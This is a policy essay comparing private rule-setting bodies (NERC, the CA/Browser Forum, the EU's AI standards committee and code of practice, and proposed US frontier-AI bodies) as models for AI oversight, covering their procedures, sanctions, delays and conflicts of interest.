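AI has created a new problem for NERC to regulate. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia briefly disturbed the voltage, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power almost simultaneously. This cut demand on the grid by some 1,500 megawatts, more than the output of a typical large nuclear reactor. When demand drops that suddenly, power stations produce more electricity than is being used, so voltage and frequency rise. Operators have to lower both before other equipment disconnects to protect itself.

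NERC formed a task force on such large users the next month, but spent most of the following eighteen months on studies, workshops and the first alert. In March 2026 it decided to speed up and promised to file an initial standard by the end of the year. On 16 July FERC made that date compulsory, calling for "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026).

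The work then went faster than planned. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) had scheduled the first comment period for August and the board's vote for December. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the rules passed their final ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reported in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November. NERC took about eight months to get from an authorised request to a filing, compared with almost two years for the first winter rules.

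FERC's order was not the only reason for the deadline, because NERC had chosen the same one four months earlier. NERC also narrowed the task by limiting the first standard to the most urgent measures, and FERC wants a plan for the rest by March 2027. The first standard would apply to computing sites that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. Even this limited step is new for NERC. National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026) explains that NERC has traditionally regulated the companies that run the grid and treated their customers' demand as a given.

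In early December 2026, two years and five months after the Virginia incident, the rules were still not binding. FERC took between two and five and a half months to approve each of the main winter filings. A review of similar length would end in the first half of 2027, and data centre owners would probably get time to prepare after that.

### A levy on electricity and a board without utilities

NERC's budget was about $114 million in 2024, and it employs roughly 250 people. Including the six regional organisations, the total budget was around $270 million, or about $170,000 for each of the roughly 1,600 companies and public bodies on NERC's register. That is less than half of what FINRA plans to spend per firm. But engineers paid by their employers, not by NERC, do much of the drafting, so the figure understates the resources behind the standards. Relying on these engineers also makes NERC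 dependent on the companies it regulates for expertise.

Electricity users fund NERC through their bills. NERC divides the cost among the utilities that supply customers, in proportion to the electricity those customers consume. Americans and Canadians use about 4.6 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so a household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays around 60 cents a year towards the $270 million. FERC approves the budget. Income from fines reduces a later levy, so NERC does not profit from them. A utility that is unhappy with NERC can't deprive it of funds the way a large member state can deprive the chemical weapons inspectorate.

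NERC's board is also more independent than FINRA's. In June 2026 it had eleven independent trustees and the chief executive, with no seats reserved for industry. A committee representing the industry, its customers and regulators elects the trustees, who may not have financial ties to the companies NERC oversees. The industry exerts influence mainly through the drafting teams and the ballot. Because FERC has the final say, NERC's rulemaking is also less vulnerable to constitutional challenge than FINRA's disciplinary work.

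Companies that own data centres already take part in NERC's work. In February 2026 NERC's board appointed a Google employee to one of the large-customer seats on the technical committee that oversees its work on large loads. Google understands its own equipment better than NERC does, and it has an obvious interest in rules that cost little to follow. One company's view is unlikely to prevail, because the committee has members from many other sectors, including utilities that bear the consequences when a data centre disconnects. An AI standards body with only a handful of frontier developers as members would lack this check unless its founders also gave votes to customers and others exposed to the risks.

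## The CA/Browser Forum: private rules for website certificates

The CA/Browser Forum is a group of companies that writes the rules for website certificates, the files that websites use to prove their identity. Unlike INPO, FINRA and NERC, it has no government agency to step in when private pressure fails. No statute created it, no supervisor approves its rules, and it cannot fine anyone. Certificate issuers follow the rules because Chrome, Safari and other browsers refuse certificates from issuers that break them.

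### What a certificate does

When someone opens a bank's website, encryption hides the traffic from eavesdroppers but does not prove that the bank is at the other end. An impostor who controls the network, such as a hostile internet provider, could answer in the bank's place and encrypt the traffic too.

A certificate prevents this by tying the site's name to a public key, a long number that matches a secret key only the site holds. Before issuing one, a certificate authority, usually a company, checks that the applicant controls the name, often by asking it to put a particular code on the site. The authority then signs the certificate digitally. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities and accepts a certificate if the signature traces back to one of them, the name matches and the certificate has not expired. Otherwise it warns the user.

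The weakness of this system is that almost any authority on the list can vouch for any site. A bank may choose its own authority carefully, but an attacker can still impersonate the bank with a false certificate from a careless authority. Bits of Freedom's *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011) reported that hundreds of companies sold certificates, with little supervision beyond the browser makers' conditions. If 100 authorities each had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious breach each year, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, and every website would be exposed to it.

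### Two groups of voters

The Forum has two groups of voting members, the authorities and the makers of browsers and similar software. Its *Bylaws* require a new rule to win two thirds of the votes cast by the authorities and a majority of those cast by the browser makers. Each group can therefore block a rule, which no single segment can do at NERC.

Members discuss a proposal for at least seven days and vote on it over the next seven. A review of patent claims usually takes another 30 days, so a rule could take effect about 44 days after a member proposes it, plus a few days for paperwork. That is slightly less than the seven weeks that a leading AI model now keeps its lead.

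The Forum has no corporate status, so it has no staff, and its members' employees do the work. The *Bylaws* also state that it has "no regulatory or industry powers over its members or others". Of the four jobs of oversight, it does only the first, writing the rules. Auditors and outside researchers do most of the verification. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust and can drop one without asking the Forum.

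### Three authorities that lost the browsers' trust

In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and on 10 July began to issue false certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the report of an investigation for the Dutch government, identified 531 of them. One, for Google's websites, let an attacker intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but it missed the one for Google and did not warn the browser makers.

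They learned of the attack only after a Gmail user in Iran publicly reported a Chrome warning on 28 August. Chrome ran an extra check on Google's own sites, and users of other browsers would probably have seen nothing wrong. Browser makers imposed the first sanctions within two days of his report, but six weeks after DigiNotar had discovered the breach. On 30 August Mozilla (2011) announced that it had removed DigiNotar from Firefox's list of trusted authorities. Most other browser makers had followed by early September, and on 20 September a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

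Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* gives three reasons for removing DigiNotar: its failure to report the false certificates, the unknown number of them, and evidence that attackers were using them. A larger authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates after an attack that year, but it reported them immediately and Mozilla did not remove it. Some readers of Mozilla's post thought Comodo had been treated too leniently. Others replied that removing an authority that reported its mistakes would teach the rest to hide theirs, which is a good reason for treating the two differently.

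At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first kept accepting certificates that DigiNotar had issued for government websites, because officials believed that the intruder had not reached the part of the network that issued them. Within days the government changed its assessment, and Mozilla stopped accepting those certificates too.

Symantec, the American security company, was a much bigger target. It had issued about 30 per cent of all valid certificates in 2015. On 19 January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer reported that Symantec had issued certificates without proper checks. The inquiry led to a Korean partner that Symantec had supervised poorly. Google concluded that at least 30,000 certificates were unreliable, while Symantec insisted the number was 127.

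Google proposed sanctions that March and settled on a gradual plan after months of public argument. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018, 15 months after Ayer's report, and the rest that October. Mozilla and Apple also withdrew their trust. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30 per cent in the buyer.

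Entrust lost the browsers' trust without any known attack. In March 2024 it emerged that the company had issued more than 26,000 certificates that lacked a required piece of information. The error put hardly anyone in danger, but Entrust went on issuing such certificates for a time and resisted cancelling them by the deadline in the Forum's rules. On 27 June Google announced that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from 12 November, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla and Apple imposed similar bans. Existing certificates continued to work until they expired. In early 2025 another authority, Sectigo, agreed to buy Entrust's public certificate business.

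The time to the first effective sanction ranged from two days to 15 months. The sanction against DigiNotar came faster partly because attackers were using its certificates to spy on people. Size probably mattered too, because rejecting every Symantec certificate overnight would have locked Chrome users out of a large share of the web. A large authority therefore gets more time than a small one, although even Symantec could not keep its certificate business.

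### When Apple overruled the vote

Browser makers have long wanted certificates to expire sooner. A certificate can outlast its owner's control of a domain name, and any errors in it remain until it expires. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days, and an authority could issue it based on a check of the applicant that was up to 825 days old. The results of a faulty check could therefore last 1,650 days, or four and a half years.

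The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) would have cut both periods from a little over two years to 398 days. It failed because the authorities voted against it by 20 to 11, with two abstentions, although the browser makers supported it by 7 to 0. The authorities had surveyed 3,850 organisations, and 82 per cent were opposed, according to Entrust's *Apple Announces 398 Day Maximum Certificate Lifetime* (2020). Website owners complained that nobody had compared the costs with the benefits, and that some of their systems could not renew certificates automatically.

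This was the authorities' second victory. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017), an earlier attempt at a shorter limit, won the support of only one authority. Another 24 voted against it, and the browser makers split 2 to 2. A few weeks later, members compromised on 825 days in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017).

In February 2020 Apple announced at a Forum meeting that its devices would reject any certificate issued from 1 September with a lifetime of more than 398 days. Hardly any website could do without every visitor who used an iPhone. Google set the same limit for Chrome from the same date, and its *Certificate Lifetimes* states that certificates that exceed it "will not work". Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) announced a matching policy. In July the Forum added the limit to its rules, along with other requirements that browser makers had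 already imposed. Certificate authorities approved the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020) by 15 votes to 4.

The limit became binding less than a year after the Forum rejected it. Clint Wilson of Apple explained the decision on a Mozilla mailing list (*About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*, 2020). Even some supporters were uneasy about the process. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla replied to him that she would have preferred a Forum agreement, but that "the ball is already rolling".

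Doug Beattie, who worked for the certificate authority GlobalSign, objected that Apple's email, its support article and its published policy did not match. He could not tell whether a longer certificate would break Apple's rules or merely fail to work, and he found no procedure for reporting violations. Another participant, Paul Walsh, worried about the cost to website owners, who have no vote in the Forum. Apple's limit was a reasonable security measure, but Apple could have dealt with many of these complaints by holding a public consultation before it decided.

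### From 398 days to 47

In 2025 the authorities accepted a far larger cut. Clint Wilson proposed the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), with support from Sectigo, Google and Mozilla. The authorities approved it by 25 votes to 0, with five abstentions, and the browser makers by 4 to 0. The ballot also shortens how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the applicant controls the domain.

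| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

DigiCert's account, *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will Officially Reduce to 47 Days* (Davidson, 2025), calls the debate "hotly contested" and says the proposal went through several versions. Software for automatic renewal had also become more common since 2019. But the certificate authorities had learned in 2020 that defeating a ballot might not stop the browser makers, which probably made compromise more attractive.

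Discussion opened on 28 January 2025, and Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Results of Review Period* that the ballot had taken effect on 16 May. The decision took 108 days, but the first lower limit became binding ten months later, and the last will become binding almost four years after the decision. The Forum allowed this time because many website owners still renewed certificates by hand.

The 2026 step took effect on schedule. One authority, SSL.com, switched to 198-day certificates four days early, according to an update to *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. Website owners have had little extra work so far. A 200-day certificate issued on the first day expired at the beginning of October, so by December most owners had needed to renew at most once. A 398-day certificate issued just before the change lasts until April 2027. Owners will face more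 difficulty in 2029, when a website will need about eight certificates a year and renewing by hand will be impractical for most organisations.

### Paid auditors and public logs

Browser makers require certificate authorities to pass regular audits, but the authorities choose and pay their auditors, a conflict of interest that AI auditors may share. PricewaterhouseCoopers had audited DigiNotar and certified that it met two European standards for issuing certificates. After the attack, the Dutch telecoms regulator found that DigiNotar had violated one of those standards on many points, according to DShield's *DigiNotar looses their accreditation for qualified certificates*.

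The intruder had taken control of all eight of DigiNotar's certificate-issuing servers and could alter their activity records, which were stored on the same machines. *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, a decision by the regulator ACM, states that officials demanded the latest audit report but used the findings of the breach investigation to decide whether DigiNotar had broken the rules.

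None of this proves that the auditors were dishonest. In an audit report on DigiNotar for PricewaterhouseCoopers, de Bruijn (2008) had warned that "errors or fraud may occur and not be detected". Auditors look at samples and procedures over a limited period, and an intruder can break in after the audit ends. But browser makers needed a way to find false certificates without relying on the authority's own records.

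After the attack on DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of certificates. Before issuing a certificate, an authority submits its contents to several logs, usually run by other organisations. Each log returns a signed receipt, which commits its operator to publishing the entry, normally within a day. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate, and Chrome and Safari reject new certificates without them.

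The operator of a log cannot delete an entry without being detected. The log computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Any change to an old entry would change that final fingerprint, which the operator has already signed and published. Proving that a certificate is in the log is also easy, because each round halves the number of fingerprints. A log with a billion entries needs only about 30 rounds (2^30 ≈ 1.07 billion), and a proof needs only one fingerprint from each round.

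Anyone can search the logs. A bank can look for certificates in its own name and challenge any it did not request, and a researcher can check millions of certificates for technical errors. Ayer found the improper Symantec certificates this way. When GoDaddy issued certificates that were valid for longer than the 398-day limit, Ryan Sleevi of Google linked to one in *GoDaddy*, a report on Mozilla's public bug tracker, and anyone could inspect it. GoDaddy had signed the certificate itself, so it could hardly deny the evidence.

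However, the logs help only if somebody checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority issued twelve certificates for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a large network company, without its permission. The certificates were in the logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them until September 2025 and admitted that its monitoring had failed. Logs also don't show how well an authority protects its servers, so audits are still needed, although the logs make them less important.

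Chrome first required the logs for all new certificates issued after 30 April 2018, six years and eight months after the attack on DigiNotar became public. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about 50 times in that period. Browser makers could drop an untrustworthy authority within days because they already had the means, but building a new verification system and persuading hundreds of companies to use it took years.

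### The independence of the browser makers

The browser makers are more independent of the companies they oversee than FINRA is, because they do not depend on the authorities for money. They also have a commercial reason to be strict, because users may blame the browser if an impostor steals their passwords. Website owners pay the authorities but, as ENISA's *Operation Black Tulip* points out, have little incentive to choose a more secure one.

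But few companies hold this power. Only Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla voted as browser makers in 2025, and Chrome alone accounts for about two thirds of web browsing. Mozilla is a limited check on Google because it gets most of its revenue from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine.

Google also issues certificates, through Google Trust Services, so it can exclude its own competitors from the market. The Forum's *Bylaws* require a company that qualifies for both groups to vote in only one, and Google votes as a browser maker, but the conflict of interest remains. Shorter certificate lifetimes, for example, favour authorities with automatic renewal, and Google offers automated certificates for free. There is no good evidence that Google dropped Symantec or Entrust to help its own business. Other browser makers reached similar conclusions. The evidence against both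 companies was also public, and a case with less public evidence would be harder to judge.

An authority that loses the browsers' trust also has nowhere to appeal. In 2011 Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's post on DigiNotar, complained that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner". Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Firefox, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. This was a fair answer while attackers were using the certificates, because waiting for a hearing would have left people exposed. It is less convincing in a case like Entrust's, where there was no emergency and the main browsers all imposed the same penalty. An independent panel could have reviewed the decision during the months before it took effect.

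The European Union has begun to limit the browser makers' discretion. A 2024 law requires browsers to recognise a special class of certificates from issuers that European governments have approved. Browser makers can still take precautions if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify the public authorities.

### An AI equivalent of the browser's refusal

An AI standards body without legal powers would need similar help from companies or agencies that stand between developers and their customers. Cloud companies come closest to the browser makers' position. They could refuse to run a model that had not passed the body's tests, and could cut off an offender within hours. But they have much larger conflicts of interest than browser makers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google builds frontier models itself. A developer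 with its own data centres could also ignore the cloud companies.

Apple and Google could remove an AI app from their stores, but people could still use the model through a website, and businesses could connect to it directly. Insurers could refuse to cover an untested model, but this would be a strong sanction only if the law or major customers required insurance. Government buyers could demand certification in their contracts without a new law, but a developer might prefer to lose those sales. Each of these sanctions would be weaker than rejection by Chrome, though together they might influence a company that sells to large organisations.

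AI models would still be harder to judge than certificates. A browser can check a certificate's lifetime by comparing two dates, and a domain's owner knows whether it requested the certificate. No such check can show that a model is safe to release. A public log of a model's version, test results and later changes would make it harder for a developer to substitute a different model after testing, but it could not show that the tests were good enough. A cloud company would therefore often have to refuse a model on disputed evidence, and the developer would have good reason to demand a hearing.

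Browsers also check a site's certificate every time someone connects, so browser makers can make every copy of that certificate useless with one update. A cloud company has similar control over a model that runs only on its servers, but none over copies that other people run from published weights.

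## European AI standards: a private body at work on AI itself

The European Union (EU) already relies on private standards bodies to help regulate AI. Its AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The Act describes these requirements only in general terms. Article 9, for instance, requires any remaining risk to be "acceptable" but doesn't define how much risk that is. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations in Brussels, are writing the technical detail. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries, such as DIN in Germany.

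### How a private text gains legal effect

The EU has divided the work this way since 1985, for products ranging from toys to medical devices. The European Commission, its executive, requests a standard. CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities then presume that a company following this harmonised standard meets the legal requirements it covers. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then prove in some other way that they comply with a vaguely worded law, which is usually more expensive and less certain.

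CEN and CENELEC only write the rules. For most high-risk systems, the company itself assesses whether it complies. National authorities can investigate, and the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

AI is harder to standardise than toys because a laboratory can measure how quickly a doll burns, but has no comparable test for whether a hiring program treats women fairly enough. *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, cites two French academics who observed that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee writing the AI standards, told the group that standards bodies tend to regulate processes more than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce.

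### Experts draft, countries vote

CEN and CENELEC set up that committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. By May 2025 it had more than 300 experts from 24 countries, and over 1,000 other specialists followed its work in national committees, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* (2025). A national standards body appoints each expert, but in the working groups that write the drafts, the experts speak for themselves or their employers. They try to reach consensus, which means that no important group keeps up its opposition.

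A draft goes to the Enquiry, a public consultation in which national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Another 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including trade unions and consumer groups, can comment but not vote. The working group then revises the draft, and the national bodies approve or reject it in a Formal Vote, in which larger countries' votes carry more weight. Seven Commission officials observe the committee's work and explain what the law requires, but they do not draft or vote.

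### Why an existing standard was not enough

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and compliance assessment.

The committee could have saved time by adopting international standards. The best-known candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in December 2023. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI. To be certified, an organisation must set a policy on AI, assess risks, assign responsibilities and review its performance. It can choose which of the standard's controls to apply, provided it justifies its choices. An auditor checks whether these procedures exist and whether staff follow them.

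Such a certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, and the auditor does not test how safe its models are. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. It may be a sign of good management, but it does not show whether Anthropic's next model could break into computer systems.

The European Commission concluded that the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the AI Act's requirements for quality management. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it explained that "risk" means something fundamentally different in the standard and in the Act. The standard deals largely with risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act deals with harm to people's health, safety and rights.

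JTC 21 therefore wrote a European standard on quality management, EN 18286. It also declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with the international bodies, citing the "specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). These decisions were reasonable, but they delayed the start of much of the work. Like the standard it replaced, EN 18286 is limited because it governs how a company works. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the standards work, warned that a company "can tick all the boxes" and its system may still do harm.

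### Forty-one months to the first standard

The standards were due by August 2025. That February, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. In April, CEN and CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would run into 2026. On 30 September, their technical board put off new projects that the Commission had not requested, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

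Two weeks later, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If a draft passed the Enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a Formal Vote and address the comments in the standard's next version.

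The two bodies called this an exceptional and temporary step. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several key people involved opposed it, and the law firm CMS reported warnings from committee members that it could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A country might, for example, vote for a draft while pointing out a serious error, and companies would design their products around the error until the next version appeared.

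The first standard came out in the summer of 2026. The history of EN 18286 shows where the time went.

| Stage of EN 18286 | End of stage | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|
| From the Commission's request to a project on quality management | September 2024 | 16 months |
| Drafting | October 2025 | 13 months |
| Enquiry | January 2026 | 3 months |
| Revision and adoption | July 2026 | 6 months |
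| Commission's review and citation | October 2026 | 3 months |

The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The process took about 41 months. At the recent pace, the leading AI model would change about 25 times in that period. The slow start caused more of the delay than voting did, as with NERC's winter rules for power plants.

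Risk management is arguably the most important of the ten subjects, and its standard is further behind. The draft should have gone to the Enquiry in February 2025 but did so only in May 2026, and the German comment period ended on 11 November. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) forecasts publication on 30 March 2027, so this standard will also miss the emergency measures' target of the end of 2026. None of the standards on the other eight subjects was out when EN 18286 appeared in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) still described cybersecurity and logging as areas that later standards would support.

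EN 18286 took 41 months, which is quick for a European standard. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a reform to cut the average development time from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. Even the new target is longer than EN 18286 took. The reform would set firmer deadlines and let other organisations contribute to urgent or highly specialised standards, but a four-year average would still be far too slow for tests of frontier models.

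### How the delay postponed the law

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the aim was to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" ready first, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article cites reports that large technology companies had lobbied for looser rules and that Washington had also raised concerns. The lack of standards was a problem for companies, and it also gave opponents of the Act a respectable argument for delay.

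The Commission proposed tying the starting date to when the standards and other aids were ready, up to a final limit. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Duties for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into other products from 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). Governments gave final approval on 29 June 2026, less than five weeks before the old deadline.

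The response time for the high-risk rules is therefore still increasing. It will reach about four and a half years from the Commission's request when the first duties become binding, even though one standard is already in the Official Journal.

This outcome shows a weakness in relying on a private body to complete a law. Companies that employ many of the experts can benefit from a delay because it postpones their compliance costs. Nobody has shown that companies slowed the drafting on purpose, but an AI law should not give them a reason to. Fixed dates weaken that incentive more than the Commission's original proposal would have, because the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the committee has finished.

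Under Article 41 of the Act, the Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so and might issue guidance instead. Writing the specifications would have required staff and annoyed industry, but a credible threat to do so might have made the committee work faster.

Some critics object to the Act's content more than to its timetable. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time.

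### A code written in nine months

The EU used a faster method, a code of practice, for general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more relevant to frontier developers than JTC 21's standards, which cover high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, governments, universities and civil society could comment on successive drafts. The process took just over nine months, from the first meeting on 30 September 2024 to the final text on 10 July 2025. The Code was ten weeks late but came out before the duties it explains took effect that August.

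| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
| Authors | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | Independent experts appointed by the AI Office |
| Procedure | Consensus, public consultation and national votes | Three drafts for comment, then a final text |
| Legal effect | Presumption of compliance | A recognised way to show compliance, with no presumption |
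| Time taken | 41 months from request to first citation | 9 months from first meeting to publication |

The independent experts could overrule an objection after hearing it, whereas a JTC 21 working group has to keep negotiating. The experts also had an easier task in some ways, because their Code is aimed at a small number of developers, while the committee's standards have to suit everything from exam software to medical devices.

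The Code was written quickly partly because it left difficult choices to the developers. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and covers dangers such as cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Developers must assess these risks, involve outside evaluators in many cases and report serious incidents, but each developer decides how much risk is acceptable. A harmonised standard should be more exact, because the Commission's checklist calls for reproducible tests and objectively verifiable requirements. JTC 21 has not yet shown that it can write such tests for AI.

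The faster procedure also meant that companies had not agreed to the text in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, but Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that refuses to sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way.

Independent authorship did not keep lobbyists away either. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* covers a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early on. For example, model developers had separate workshops with the lead authors. The authors needed some of this contact to learn how developers test their models, but other participants had less opportunity to respond.

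CEN and CENELEC defend their slower method by arguing that consensus produces better standards with wider support. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation to member governments, acknowledged that consensus takes time and that many of the experts were new to drafting. Because standards are voluntary, companies are more likely to adopt one that they helped write and know they can follow. This argument is strong for the many small firms that sell high-risk software and have little contact with regulators, but weaker for frontier developers. Most of the largest developers signed the Code without having voted on it, probably because each would otherwise have had to persuade the AI Office separately that it complied.

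### Who can afford to take part

CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts who write the standards. Employers cover the experts' time and travel, and participants usually have to join a national standards body and pay its fees. This gives JTC 21 far more expertise than CEN and CENELEC could afford to hire, but it favours organisations with money.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online profiles and found 143 people who said they worked on the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together making up 55 per cent of the group. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society. The group included four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

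The sample covers fewer than half of the experts, and consultants may be more likely than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman cites a March 2025 questionnaire with a different result, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. But those results are on a closed platform, and the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory two months earlier that industry was still in the majority. Neither figure is reliable enough to establish whether industry has a majority.

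Numbers alone may also understate the influence of large companies. A multinational can join the standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Consultants do not have to reveal their clients. National votes offer some protection, but a company active in many countries can try to influence those too.

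Civil society groups do take part in the work. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and an association for small businesses leads the group that wrote EN 18286. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but these grants have to cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission admits that such groups still struggle with the length of the process, its cost and a shortage of people who understand standards.

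### Closed meetings and paid texts

The public cannot easily check who is influencing the drafts. The code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's names or employers. The online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. The Commission has to approve the standards, but when Corporate Europe Observatory asked it for the experts' affiliations, it answered that it had no documents with that information.

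The campaign group wants the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, including declarations of interest. The Commission objects that those rules would exclude AI companies altogether and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. That is a good reason to allow experts with a conflict of interest, but not a reason to keep the public from knowing who they work for.

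CEN and CENELEC also depend on copyright, because their members sell the standards. In autumn 2026, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) page listed the draft on risk management at a minimum price of €173.40. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in favour of two non-profit groups that had asked the Commission for free copies of toy safety standards. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies their disclosure.

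The Commission believes the ruling covers a standard only after it is cited in the Official Journal. People should therefore be able to get EN 18286 from the Commission for free, but they have no similar right to drafts, minutes or lists of participants. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out in April 2026 that the court had not decided whether such documents should be public (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026)). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, but her request is not legally binding.

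The reform the Commission proposed in October would put finished standards in free public repositories and require standards bodies to be more open and to include more small firms and civil society groups. Parliament and the member states still have to agree to it.

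## The proposed American standards body for AI and the auditors it would rely on

The European committee is filling in the details of an existing law. Congress has passed no comparable law for frontier models, so an American standards body would need a source of authority as well as rules. No such body existed by early December 2026, though there were several designs for one. Six companies had made a voluntary agreement with the White House and had until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

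### Four designs

Demis Hassabis published his plan for a standards body on 14 July 2026. The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any organisation whose model scored above a threshold would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first these labs would submit their models voluntarily. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would initially design tests with the labs, then later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

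Under his wording, developers would share a model "up to 30 days before release". This sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company could comply by handing over its model two days before launch. Kahn took the proposal to mean at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule.

A month earlier, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) had proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, defined at first as one trained with 10^26 operations. The FARO would depend more on paperwork than Hassabis's body would. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and attest before each major release that it had followed it. An outside firm would check this once a year. Auditors would not test the models themselves until the FARO had adopted technical standards, so at first they would only check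 whether developers had followed their own rules.

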